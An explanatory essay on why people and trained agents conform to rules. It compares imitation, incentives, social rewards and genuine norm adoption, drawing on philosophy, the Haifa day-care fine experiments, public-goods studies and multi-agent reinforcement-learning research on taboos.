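# Norms and other routes to conformity: imitation, incentives, social rewards and reasons

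## What conformity is and how it can come about

Conformity is behavior that matches what a norm requires, whatever the cause. A norm is a rule, in force in a group, about what its members must, may or must not do. Suppose that four drivers stop at a red light. The first copies the car ahead. The second has noticed a camera and fears a fine. The third stops out of habit, because a driving instructor used to scold every attempt to go on. The fourth stops because a red light means that drivers may not go on. All four conform, and an onlooker could not tell them apart. But they may act differently when conditions change, for instance when the camera breaks or the car ahead runs the light.

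Only the driver who stops because of the rule shows norm adoption, which means conforming because one takes the norm to be in force and treats that as a reason to act. It depends on a normative belief, here that drivers must not cross on red. The other drivers don't need this belief to stop. The driver who copies is imitating, which means doing what one sees others do. The one who fears the fine is responding to an incentive, a material gain or loss attached to an action. The instructor's pupil learned from disapproval, the opposite of social reward, which is approval, attention or acceptance that follows an action and makes it more likely to recur.

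Sanctions are penalties or rewards that people give others for breaking or following a norm. Fines, scoldings and praise are all sanctions. Sanctions are part of social control, the ways in which members of a group regulate one another's behavior.

A person who at first conforms for the sake of such outside rewards and penalties may come to follow the norm as an end in itself. The sociologist Talcott Parsons called this change internalization and made it the foundation of social order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), his theory holds that socialization from infancy gives people a need to conform, so that external sanctions lose their role and other people's conduct does not affect the choice. The evidence for this is mixed. In 1934 Richard LaPiere reported that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, but that the behavior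 he witnessed was tolerant. Warner and DeFleur found in 1969 that discrimination depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them, and less on what they personally thought right. Internalization may well describe how people hold some moral convictions, but it does not explain why so much conformity varies with the company people keep.

### What people expect of one another

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2016), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes that dependence part of the definition of a social norm. On this account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe most people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation) and most of those people think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). "Prefer" here means "would choose, all things considered", not "like". Someone who loves chocolate but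 is allergic to it prefers vanilla in this sense, and a parent who dislikes hitting a child may still prefer to do it because of what the neighbors would think.

The condition separates social norms from patterns that look the same from outside. People carry umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbors do, so umbrella use is a custom. Women buy very high heels because they expect others in their circle to wear them, but nobody reprimands a woman in flat shoes, so the empirical expectation alone sustains the fashion. Bicchieri speaks of a social norm only where people also believe that others think they ought to conform.

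*The Rules We Live By*, an earlier chapter from Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), states the conditions more formally. A person must know that the rule exists and that it applies to the type of situation at hand. The chapter replaces "most people" with "a sufficiently large subset" of the population, and each person may have a different threshold for what is sufficient. So a norm can exist while hardly anyone acts on it, provided that enough people would act on it if their expectations were met. Bicchieri's example is the norm of reciprocity among the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and create a debt, and an observer who counted only acts of reciprocity would have missed the norm.

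Large numbers of people can also conform to a norm that few of them support. In UNICEF figures that Bicchieri reproduces, 72.5 percent of women aged 15 to 49 in Burkina Faso in 2006 had undergone genital cutting, and 11.1 percent supported the practice. One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately dislikes a norm and wrongly assumes that the others endorse it. The figures alone cannot establish this, because the surveys asked women about their own attitudes and not about what they thought others believed. Bicchieri notes that some women may have known that others disliked the practice but had no choice.

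A convention is a different thing, at least in the sense that the philosopher David Lewis gave the word in 1969. It is a regular pattern of behavior that each person wants to follow as long as the others do, although some other pattern would have served as well. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on September 3, 1967, and the change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to be the one driver still on the left. With social norms there is usually a temptation to cheat. *The Rules We Live By* illustrates the point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

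| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
| **You defect** | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns you one more than cooperating. Suppose that both players follow a norm of cooperation. Each then ranks joint cooperation first, joint defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. Under this ranking, each player does best by matching the other's move, so the choice depends on what each expects the other to do. Bicchieri points to experiments with repeated games in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect. The account predicts this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive, since a purely selfish player may also cooperate in the early rounds to keep the other side cooperating.

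Bicchieri treats traffic lights as a convention, arguing that running a red light is dangerous and so self-interest is enough to make people stop. This is persuasive for a busy junction, but a driver who stops at an empty one at three in the morning must have some other reason, since there is nobody to collide with and stopping takes time.

### Acting in accordance with a rule and acting because of it

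Kant illustrates such a difference with a shopkeeper, and Velleman, in an introduction to Kant's *Groundwork*, compares two. One gives correct change to attract customers, while the other would prefer to shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both act in accordance with duty, but only the second acts from duty, and only that act has what Kant calls moral worth. Kant writes in the preface that conformity that is not for the sake of the law is "only very contingent and uncertain". The first shopkeeper, for example, loses his reason to be honest when serving a tourist who will never return.

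The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew a related distinction that doesn't depend on moral worth. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart begins with a gunman who demands money. We would say that the victim was obliged to hand it over but had no obligation to do so. "Obliged" describes the victim's fear of what would otherwise happen. An obligation presupposes a rule and remains even when there is nothing to fear. For example, a man who has bribed the police and will certainly escape punishment still has an obligation to report for military service.

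Hart then imagines an observer who watches a traffic signal and records only regularities. For this observer, a red light is a sign that cars will probably stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. The observer can become good at predicting who stops and who gets into trouble, and could use those predictions to live in the town without incident. The observer's record omits the fact that most drivers treat the light as a signal for them to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. People who use a rule this way, as a guide for themselves and a standard for judging others, take what Hart calls the internal point of view. Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, observes that Hart italicizes "reason" more often than any other noun in the book.

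According to Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), people who accept a rule intend to conform to it, criticize those who do not, and do not criticize others for doing the same. They express their criticism in words such as "ought" and "wrong". A habit involves only the regular behavior. Shapiro remarks, for example, that no one scolds himself for having said "um" too seldom that day. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes does not accept the law in this sense either, because he obeys it only to avoid sanctions.

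Acceptance in Hart's sense does not have to be moral. As Shapiro reads Hart, people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, deference to tradition or a wish to do as others do, and a judge may apply the law simply to collect a salary. A shopkeeper might take up honest dealing because it is good for business, but later treat it as a standard, correct a careless assistant and accept correction in turn. That shopkeeper has adopted the norm by Hart's test but still does not meet Kant's. Hart's test is more useful for distinguishing routes to conformity because it depends on how a person uses the rule, not on how they came to accept it.

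Adopting a norm does not require deliberation either. Most drivers brake without reasoning about it. Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* that people usually follow norms automatically, and that the beliefs behind their conduct become apparent only when something challenges them. A man who tells the truth without thinking about it may discover that his honesty depended on other people's when someone asks what he would do if everyone lied. The driver with the scolding instructor may therefore be acting out of habit or may have come to accept the rule, and we cannot tell which from how quickly the driver reacts.

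### How reward and training shape behavior

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Psychologists use it to model habits in people and animals, and engineers use it to train machines. In a simple version the learner keeps a number V for each action, an estimate of the reward that the action brings, and corrects the number after each attempt:

V ← V + α(r − V)

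Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and r − V is the error in its estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the learner corrects in each update.

Let each scolding from the instructor count as a reward of −1, and let α be 0.5. The estimate for driving on at red starts at 0 and changes as follows:

- After one scolding: 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5
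- After two: −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.75
- After three: −0.75 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.75) = −0.875

Stopping has earned neither praise nor blame, so its estimate is still 0, and a learner that picks the action with the higher estimate now stops every time. More complete methods keep separate estimates for different situations and take later rewards into account. But even if the instructor meant to enforce a norm, their response enters the update only as a number, and no term represents a rule.

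Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn partly in this way. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next, usually a word or part of a word. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of writing and adjust its internal values to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning trains the model further to shape its behavior, for example by using sample answers of the kind the developers want. Human ratings can also supply a reward. In a common arrangement, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

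Pre-training resembles imitation, and training on ratings resembles social reward. These resemblances concern how the behavior originates, which, as with the salaried judge, does not settle how a rule functions afterwards. The text a model learns to predict is full of people stating norms, appealing to them and arguing over them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model learns anything beyond the conduct, and the answer matters more if, as some researchers argue, agents must understand norms as norms to follow them reliably.

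### Four questions that separate the routes

*What happens when the reward or the watcher goes away?* The driver who fears a fine has no reason to stop once the camera is gone. Bicchieri argues that the wish to please, like fear, falters where nobody can observe the action or notice its effects. *Diagnosing Norms* cites an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) as evidence that some people who would feel guilty about openly taking an unfair share will take it when the other party cannot find out. A scolded driver who always stops never finds out that the scolding has ended, so the estimate for driving on stays at −0.875 indefinitely. If the driver runs three lights by accident, and each crossing saves time worth a reward of 0.2, the estimate rises to about 0.07 and driving on becomes the better option. Good conduct without a watcher is therefore weak evidence that an agent has adopted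 a norm, unless the agent has had a chance to learn that nobody is watching.

If most drivers stopped obeying a red light, those who had been obeying it for different reasons would respond differently. The driver who copies others would go through with them, while the one who fears the fine would wait for as long as the camera works. Someone who has adopted the norm might wait or go. On Bicchieri's account, a preference for following a social norm lapses when the expectations behind it fail, whereas a person who holds the rule as a moral conviction would keep to it. The adopter and the copier also respond to different evidence. One car running the light may be enough to draw the copier along, but it gives the adopter little reason to think that the rule has lapsed, and even less if the car was making way for an ambulance.

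The routes to conformity differ in how well they guide people in new situations. If a traffic light fails and a police officer directs traffic by hand, imitation helps a driver only if there is someone to copy, and fear of a fine helps only if the driver can guess what would incur one. A trained habit helps to the extent that the new situation resembles the old ones. A driver who understands the rule can work out that the officer's raised hand now replaces the red light. Norms generally cover families of situations in this way. For example, people who would not cut into a line of cars do not push ahead at a pastry shop either. Norms may also not apply to a situation that looks similar on the surface. Bicchieri notes that a duty to return favors may not apply when the favor was a bribe.

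How people react when someone else breaks a rule can help show why they follow it themselves. To a driver who cares only about fines, another car running a red light is at most evidence about whether the camera works. Hart says that for people who accept the rule, a violation is a reason for hostility as well as a basis for predicting it. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had students cut into lines at ticket counters, and *Diagnosing Norms* reports that people reacted very negatively in more than half of the cases, with anything from dirty looks to shoves. But anger is ambiguous evidence of a norm, since everyone behind the intruder had lost a place, and people can also learn to scold because scolding earns approval. An objection from someone further up the line, who had lost nothing, would be stronger evidence.

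## Fines for late parents, and punishment that states the rule

A fine gives people a reason to conform that is separate from the norm. If it doesn't weaken their other reasons, conformity should rise or stay the same. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this prediction in *A Fine is a Price* at day care centers in Haifa, Israel, and found that parents collected their children late more often after the centers began fining them for it.

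### The Haifa day-care centers

The two economists followed ten private centers for 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. The centers closed at four in the afternoon. The contract did not specify what would happen if a parent came later, but in practice a teacher stayed with the child. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centers put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed. At the start of week 17 they cancelled the fine without explanation. The other four centers never had a fine and were the control group.

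| Average late arrivals per center per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centers) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centers | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant, and the control centers showed no trend. Lateness increased gradually under the fine, from an average of 6.5 late arrivals at the six centers in the first week, slightly fewer than before, to 17.2 by the fourth.

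### Why lateness rose

The best-known explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a purchase. Parents may at first have thought the teacher who stayed late was doing them a favor that they shouldn't abuse. Once the extra time had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without guilt. The price was also reasonable. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

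Economists call this crowding out, because a payment or penalty displaces the reasons people already had. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reviews other apparent cases. In one, some Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered compensation. In another, moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students were willing to give, while larger payments increased it again.

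The purchase explanation does not easily explain the last four weeks in Haifa. Once the fine was removed, staying late was a favor again, so parents should have gone back to doing it sparingly. To explain why they did not, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

Their other main explanation needs no norm at all. Before the fine, parents did not know what a center would do to someone who was late too often. It might have expelled the child. The fine gave them reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Gneezy and Rustichini sketch a game in which some owners are strict and can expel a child, while others are mild and can only charge a fine. Parents cannot tell which type they face, so at first they keep their lateness low. An owner who introduces a fine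 thereby shows that she is mild. From then on, a parent who is late by an amount d gains

(v − f) × d

where v is the value of each unit of lateness to the parent and f is the fine for it. The model assumes that v is greater than f, so the parent does best by being as late as possible. Removing the fine only raises the gain to v × d, since the parent still knows that the owner is mild. The model therefore accounts for all three phases, and the slow climb in weeks 5 to 8 is what one would expect if parents were testing how the centers would react.

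There may also have been a tipping point. If the teacher has to stay for other children anyway, one more late parent adds almost no burden for the center, so parents may be punctual when most others are and late when many others are. If the fine pushed the centers from general punctuality to widespread lateness, its effects would have lasted.

If the information explanation is right, the Haifa parents had been punctual partly because they feared an unknown penalty, like the driver who stops because of the camera, and the fine replaced it with a known, small one. The data are compatible with few parents having adopted a norm of punctuality in the first place, although the study is often cited as a case of a fine destroying a norm. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not rule out either account, but they cite another of their experiments as evidence for a change in perception. Students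 who had received 60 shekels for taking an IQ test did worse when promised an extra 0.1 shekel per correct answer than when nobody mentioned further payment. Those students had no unknown penalty to learn about, although the experiment tested a reward rather than a fine.

### Later tests of the result

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had gone as described. In *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* (2005), excerpted on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk with the teachers.

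*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported a follow-up with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested, including the managers' consent to his calling them. It again covered ten centers, six of which imposed a 10-shekel fine. Lateness rose under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The study also recorded each family separately, and the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This counts somewhat against the idea that the fine dissolved a norm, since one might expect the largest change among parents whom the norm had been holding back. But a parent who finishes work at two has no use for extra time at any price, so the pattern does not settle the question.

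*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, reports a survey with the opposite result. People recruited online read a description of the day-care situation, and fines reduced the lateness they anticipated. The researchers also did not find the shift in moral and social concerns that the purchase explanation predicts. But the survey measured how people expect to react to a fine they have only read about. In Haifa, too, lateness was no higher in the first week and increased only as parents gained experience of the fine.

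Deschamps and Pénin studied a real fine that seems to have worked. In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to charge parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centers. Late pick-ups fell by about 40 percent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The fine ranged from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on the family's income, and the town reserved the right to exclude children whose parents were persistently late. A working group that included parents had spent a year on the scheme, and the town justified it mainly by the effect of lateness on staff rather than its cost.

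The size of the drop is uncertain, because only 11 centers had usable records for 2012 and the study had no control group. Lateness rose in three of them. The comparison with Haifa also cannot show which difference between the schemes mattered. A fine that grows with the delay should deter more than a fixed one under any theory. Under the information explanation, the threat of exclusion would matter most, because it kept parents unsure of the worst that could happen.

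The part of the Haifa result that still stands is an increase in lateness, which the same two researchers found twice, in one country, with a small flat fine. This shows that a penalty can backfire, but not that penalties usually do, or that they do so by damaging a norm.

### Separating the cost of a punishment from its message

The notice in Haifa stated the closing time and the amount of the fine, and gave no reason except that some parents had been coming late. In Asnières the penalty came with an explanation. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that sanctions are mainly messages. If he is right, the explanation may have mattered as much as the money. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) tested penalties and explanations separately in a laboratory at the University of Valencia.

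Their 144 students played a public goods game in fixed groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. As in the prisoner's dilemma, holding back pays each player but leaves the group worse off. After each round the players saw what the others had given. The first ten and last ten rounds were the same for everyone. In rounds 11 to 20, the groups had different ways of responding to one another, with twelve groups in each treatment:

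- **Punishment alone.** A player could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three.
- **Message alone.** A player could send the sentence "One should contribute X", fill in the number and choose a reason: that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would otherwise be consequences.
- **Both.** A player could do either or both.

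| Average contribution (out of 20) | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Message alone | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Messages raised contributions quickly, but the effect faded. In rounds 11 to 15, players who could only send messages gave about as much as those who could also punish, but in rounds 16 to 20 they gave much less. Players who had both options rarely needed to punish. They assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 among players who could only punish, and they earned 31 percent more over the ten rounds because they contributed more and punished less.

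Andrighetto and colleagues found that, compared with the first ten rounds, contributions in rounds 16 to 20 were 4.4 tokens higher with punishment, 1.6 higher with messages and 6.2 higher with both. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so these results do not quite establish that punishment and messages reinforce each other, as the paper argues.

The stronger evidence comes from the last ten rounds, when nobody could punish or send messages. Contributions then declined in all three treatments, but the groups that had used both punishment and messages still gave slightly more on average than they had in the first ten rounds, while the others gave considerably less. Contributions had also been falling in the first ten rounds, before anyone could punish, and no group played all 30 rounds without either option. We therefore do not know how far contributions would have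 fallen anyway, or whether punishment alone made people less cooperative.

Andrighetto and colleagues attribute the results to a "norm psychology", a capacity to detect norms and track how prominent they are in a group. On this view, a message makes the norm known and punishment keeps it prominent. They also simulated agents with a drive to earn more and a drive to follow the norm. The drive to follow the norm strengthened as the norm became more prominent. The agents' behaviour followed a pattern similar to the students'. Because the researchers programmed this drive into the agents, the simulation shows that such a drive could produce the results, but not that the students had one.

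A simpler explanation may be that each message contained a number, which a group can coordinate on. Players could also work out from the number how much they had to give to avoid punishment, without believing that they ought to give anything. A further treatment in which players proposed a number without the word "should" would have helped to separate these explanations.

A punishment may also fail to convey the norm if people suspect the punisher's motives. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that people contributed less to others after being punished by outsiders who were paid to do it. They argue that the payment obscures why the punisher acts and what the norm is. The groups did not notice the problem and paid for severe punishment, which reduced cooperation further. The Haifa owners kept the money from the fines, which may have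 made it easier for parents to see the fine as a charge.

### When strict controls are relaxed

Incentives may also affect what people think is appropriate even after the incentives change. *Norms, Conformity, and Controls* (Tayler and Bloomfield, 2011) describes an experiment on formal controls, the mechanisms an organization imposes to encourage or discourage behavior. The controls affected people's sense of what was appropriate and, indirectly, how closely they followed those around them. Both effects persisted after the controls changed. *Controls and the Asymmetric Stickiness of Norms* (Emett, Guymon and colleagues, 2014) reports that people who started under strong controls tended to think selfish behavior was appropriate, while those who started under weak controls tended to think it was inappropriate and paid more attention to what others did.

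Emett and colleagues ran a follow-up with 174 students that shows how this can happen. In each round a student received 10 laboratory dollars and a request to give 5 of them to a fund that benefited another participant. An audit might follow, with a penalty of twice any shortfall. If p is the probability of an audit and c the amount given, the student could expect to keep

10 − c − 2p(5 − c)

In the first two rounds, half the students faced a 90 percent chance of an audit. They could expect to keep $5 if they gave the full amount and $1 if they gave nothing. The other half faced no audits and would keep $5 if they gave the full amount and $10 if they gave nothing. From the third round on, everyone faced a 45 percent chance of an audit, so students would keep an average of $5.50 if they gave nothing, compared with $5 if they gave the full amount.

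All the students now had the same slight incentive to give nothing, and they had not yet seen what anyone else gave. Yet in round 3, students who had started with strict audits gave $2.93 on average, while those who had started without audits gave $3.53. Emett and colleagues infer that strict audits had led students to see selfishness as appropriate. They did not ask the students about this directly, because the question might have influenced later choices. The difference could also come from contrast, since a 45 percent chance of an audit may seem lax after 90 percent and strict after none.

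The effect of the strict audits was not permanent, at least in the laboratory. Some students then saw three peers who gave the full $5 or nearly all of it. Among those who had started with strict audits, average giving rose from 55 to 70 percent of the requested amount, close to the 76 percent given by students who saw the same peers but had started without audits.

### What incentives can obtain without a norm

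With a large enough penalty and reliable detection, an organization can make people conform even if they care nothing for the norm. A wholly selfish student, for example, would have given the full $5 under the 90 percent audit. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and note that many American day-care centers charge high fees that grow with the delay and seem to have few late parents. But such incentives work only while they last, as with the traffic camera, and they secure only the behavior they cover, so a Haifa parent who came nine minutes late paid nothing.

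Where people already follow a norm, a penalty can support it by protecting them from being the only ones who do. Deschamps and Pénin suggest that parents try to be punctual because they believe other parents do the same, and that unpunished lateness could therefore spread. Bicchieri describes this kind of conditional preference in *The Rules We Live By*. A penalty is more likely to have this effect if people can tell which rule it enforces and why, as they could in Valencia when punishment came with a message. It is more likely to weaken the norm if it gives people reason to think they may break the rule as long as they pay, or that nobody expects them to act well unless someone is checking.

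The amount of the fine matters for both purposes. The working group in Asnières wanted an hour's delay to cost more than a babysitter. Lateness would then no longer be a bargain for parents who were indifferent to the rule, and the others would be less likely to mistake the fine for the price of a service.

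## Reward-maximizing agents that learn a food taboo

The parents in Haifa and the students in Valencia already knew what a rule was before anyone fined or punished them, so those studies cannot show what penalties achieve on their own. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies learners without that knowledge, simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning in a world where one kind of berry is poisonous. The agents learned to avoid the poison only when they could earn points by punishing one another for eating it. For part of the training, they did better still when a second taboo banned eating a harmless berry.

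### A world of berries

The world is a grid of 33 by 12 squares. Each episode lasts 1,000 time steps and has eight agents, newly drawn at random from a population of 12. On each step an agent can move, turn or fire a "punishing beam" at another agent nearby. It sees only the 15-by-15 area around it, as colored pixels.

Berries of 24 types, each a different color, grow on the grid. An agent eats a berry by moving onto its square and receives 4 points. The berries regrow so readily that the agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries also give 4 points when eaten, but they are poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps later, and from then on each berry the agent eats gives 1 point instead of 4. No agent can see who is poisoned.

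An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked. The others see it in a different color, but the agent itself sees no change, because Köster and colleagues wanted a violation to exist only in the eyes of others. The mark lasts until another agent hits the offender with the beam. The payoffs from the beam depend on the mark:

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
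| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the "no rules" condition, no berry was taboo, so no agent became marked and firing the beam always lost points. In the "important rule" condition, only the poisonous berry was taboo. In the "silly rule" condition, the poisonous berry and one harmless type were taboo.

The label "silly" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which calls a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. A dress code is an example, while a speed limit is an important rule because it protects other drivers. The berry study, which first appeared as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), uses the terms a little differently. Its important rule protects the agent that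 follows it, since the poison harms only the agent that eats it.

Each agent has its own neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that turns the pixels into an action and a prediction of future reward. The numbers and the agent's behavior start out random. Training then adjusts the numbers using the same kind of error that changed the scolded driver's estimates.

### When breaking the taboo stops paying

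The payoffs determine how much punishment it takes to deter an agent. Let q be the chance that an agent will be hit by the beam for eating a harmless taboo berry. Ignoring delays and lost time, it can expect to gain

4 − 35q

This is positive when q is below 4/35, or about 11 percent. Above that, the agent does better to leave the berry alone. An agent that has already eaten poison gets only 1 point per berry, so a chance of 1/35, about 3 percent, is enough to deter it. The true thresholds are probably lower, because an agent that passes up a taboo berry can usually find another berry a few steps away.

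A similar calculation applies to the punisher. If m is the chance that the target is marked, a hit brings on average

15m − 20(1 − m) = 35m − 20

Firing therefore has a positive expected reward only if m is greater than 20/35, or about 57 percent. An agent that has not learned what the mark looks like must guess how many of the others have one. Once it can recognize the mark's color, it can fire only at marked agents.

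A taboo helps the group only if it saves more points than its enforcement takes away. Each punishment takes 20 points from the group. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each berry, so the group recovers those 20 points if the punishment spares an agent the effects of poison for seven berries. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry has no such direct benefit.

### What the agents learned

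| | No rules | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo berries | None | Poisonous type | Poisonous type and one harmless type |
| Populations trained | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Time spent poisoned | Did not fall | Fell | Fell faster and further |
| Group reward after initial learning | Lowest | Higher | Higher, and the highest in mid-training |

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the pink berry. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss. By the time the poison acts, an agent has eaten many other berries. The training method probably made the problem worse. The networks learned from stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and the onset of its effects never fell within the same stretch. The agents' failure over about a billion steps therefore does not show that trial and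 error can never uncover a delayed poison.

A taboo brings the loss closer to its cause. An agent that eats a pink berry may lose 35 points soon afterwards, well before the poison acts. In both conditions with a taboo, the time agents spent poisoned quickly fell below the level without rules. After initial learning, these groups also earned more in total, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

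Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods to compare the two conditions with taboos. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (t = 3.94, 3.26 and 2.43, with 28 degrees of freedom), though the difference in the sixth is no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The evidence supports a benefit in the middle of training, although Sontuoso (2024) writes in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* that the extra taboo improved long-term rewards.

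### Why a pointless taboo helped

The agents acquired their skills in a fixed order. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, since doing so costs both sides points. Next they got better at hitting marked agents, and punishments became more frequent. They started to avoid taboo berries only after that, and punishments then declined because there were fewer offenders.

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of the silly rule to the extra practice it gives enforcers. An enforcer has to spot a marked agent, chase it and aim, whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, an agent has to recognize each taboo berry before eating it, and learning to avoid one color does not teach it to avoid another. A second taboo doubles the number of taboo berries on the grid, so early in training agents commit more offenses and enforcers get more practice. Offenders are then punished faster and more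 reliably, which makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

The payoffs suggest another way the extra taboo could help. With more taboo berries, more agents are marked, so an agent that still fires indiscriminately is more likely to hit a marked one and gain overall. It then has less reason to stop using the beam before it has learned to use it well.

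This benefit depends on punishment being hard to carry out. In many game-theoretic models, "punish" is a single move that a player selects, so extra practice would make no difference. Koster and colleagues (2022) point out in a summary for the AI company DeepMind that their result is possible only because agents have to learn how to enforce and comply with rules.

The evidence for the practice explanation is weaker than the evidence for the benefit itself. The taboos were the only difference between the conditions, so the extra taboo must have caused the higher rewards. Köster and colleagues support the practice explanation mainly with correlations. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79 in the important-rule condition but only −0.39 in the silly-rule condition, which is not statistically significant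 with 15 populations. The correlation may be weaker in the silly-rule condition because nearly all of its populations punished a lot and ate little poison, so they varied little on either measure.

Tests on single agents gave similar results. The researchers placed an agent in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent, switched off learning, and timed its response for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. But none of the three conditions gave agents more practice at punishing without also adding a taboo. An experiment could do this by adding marked dummies to the grid.

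If the taboo on a harmless food helps by giving agents practice at enforcement, the benefit should fade once everyone can enforce the rules, and the taboo should then keep rewards slightly lower. Human groups may never reach that point, because they keep gaining children and newcomers who have yet to learn. The simulation had no newcomers, so it does not test this.

### Silly rules as a source of information

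Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proposed a different benefit of silly rules. Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers, although little of this seems to make the arrows fly better. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. These practices are more than habits, as others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialize with the rest of the village. An AI system that learned to make arrows by copying only the useful steps would break the group's rules.

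In their model, members of a group do not know how many others will punish violations. Each interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and a third person who breaks the governing rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points, but everyone still sees whether the bystander was a punisher. Members can leave the group at any time and receive 0 points from then on. Ignoring any other losses, staying is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers.

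Suppose a member's evidence amounts to 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. The member estimates the share of punishers at 30/50, or 60 percent, and one more non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30/51, about 59 percent. Now suppose some upheaval leaves the member unsure, with evidence worth only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. The estimate is still 60 percent, but one more non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40 percent. In a group with only important rules, members risk a point with each new observation. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, they risk a point in only one of every ten observations.

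Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members after such a loss of confidence. When 60 percent really were punishers and silly rules were little burden, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 percent of the rules were silly survived 250 rounds of important interactions, and those groups had 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilized. When only 40 percent were punishers, so members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. In both cases, the silly rules helped members judge correctly whether the group was worth staying in.

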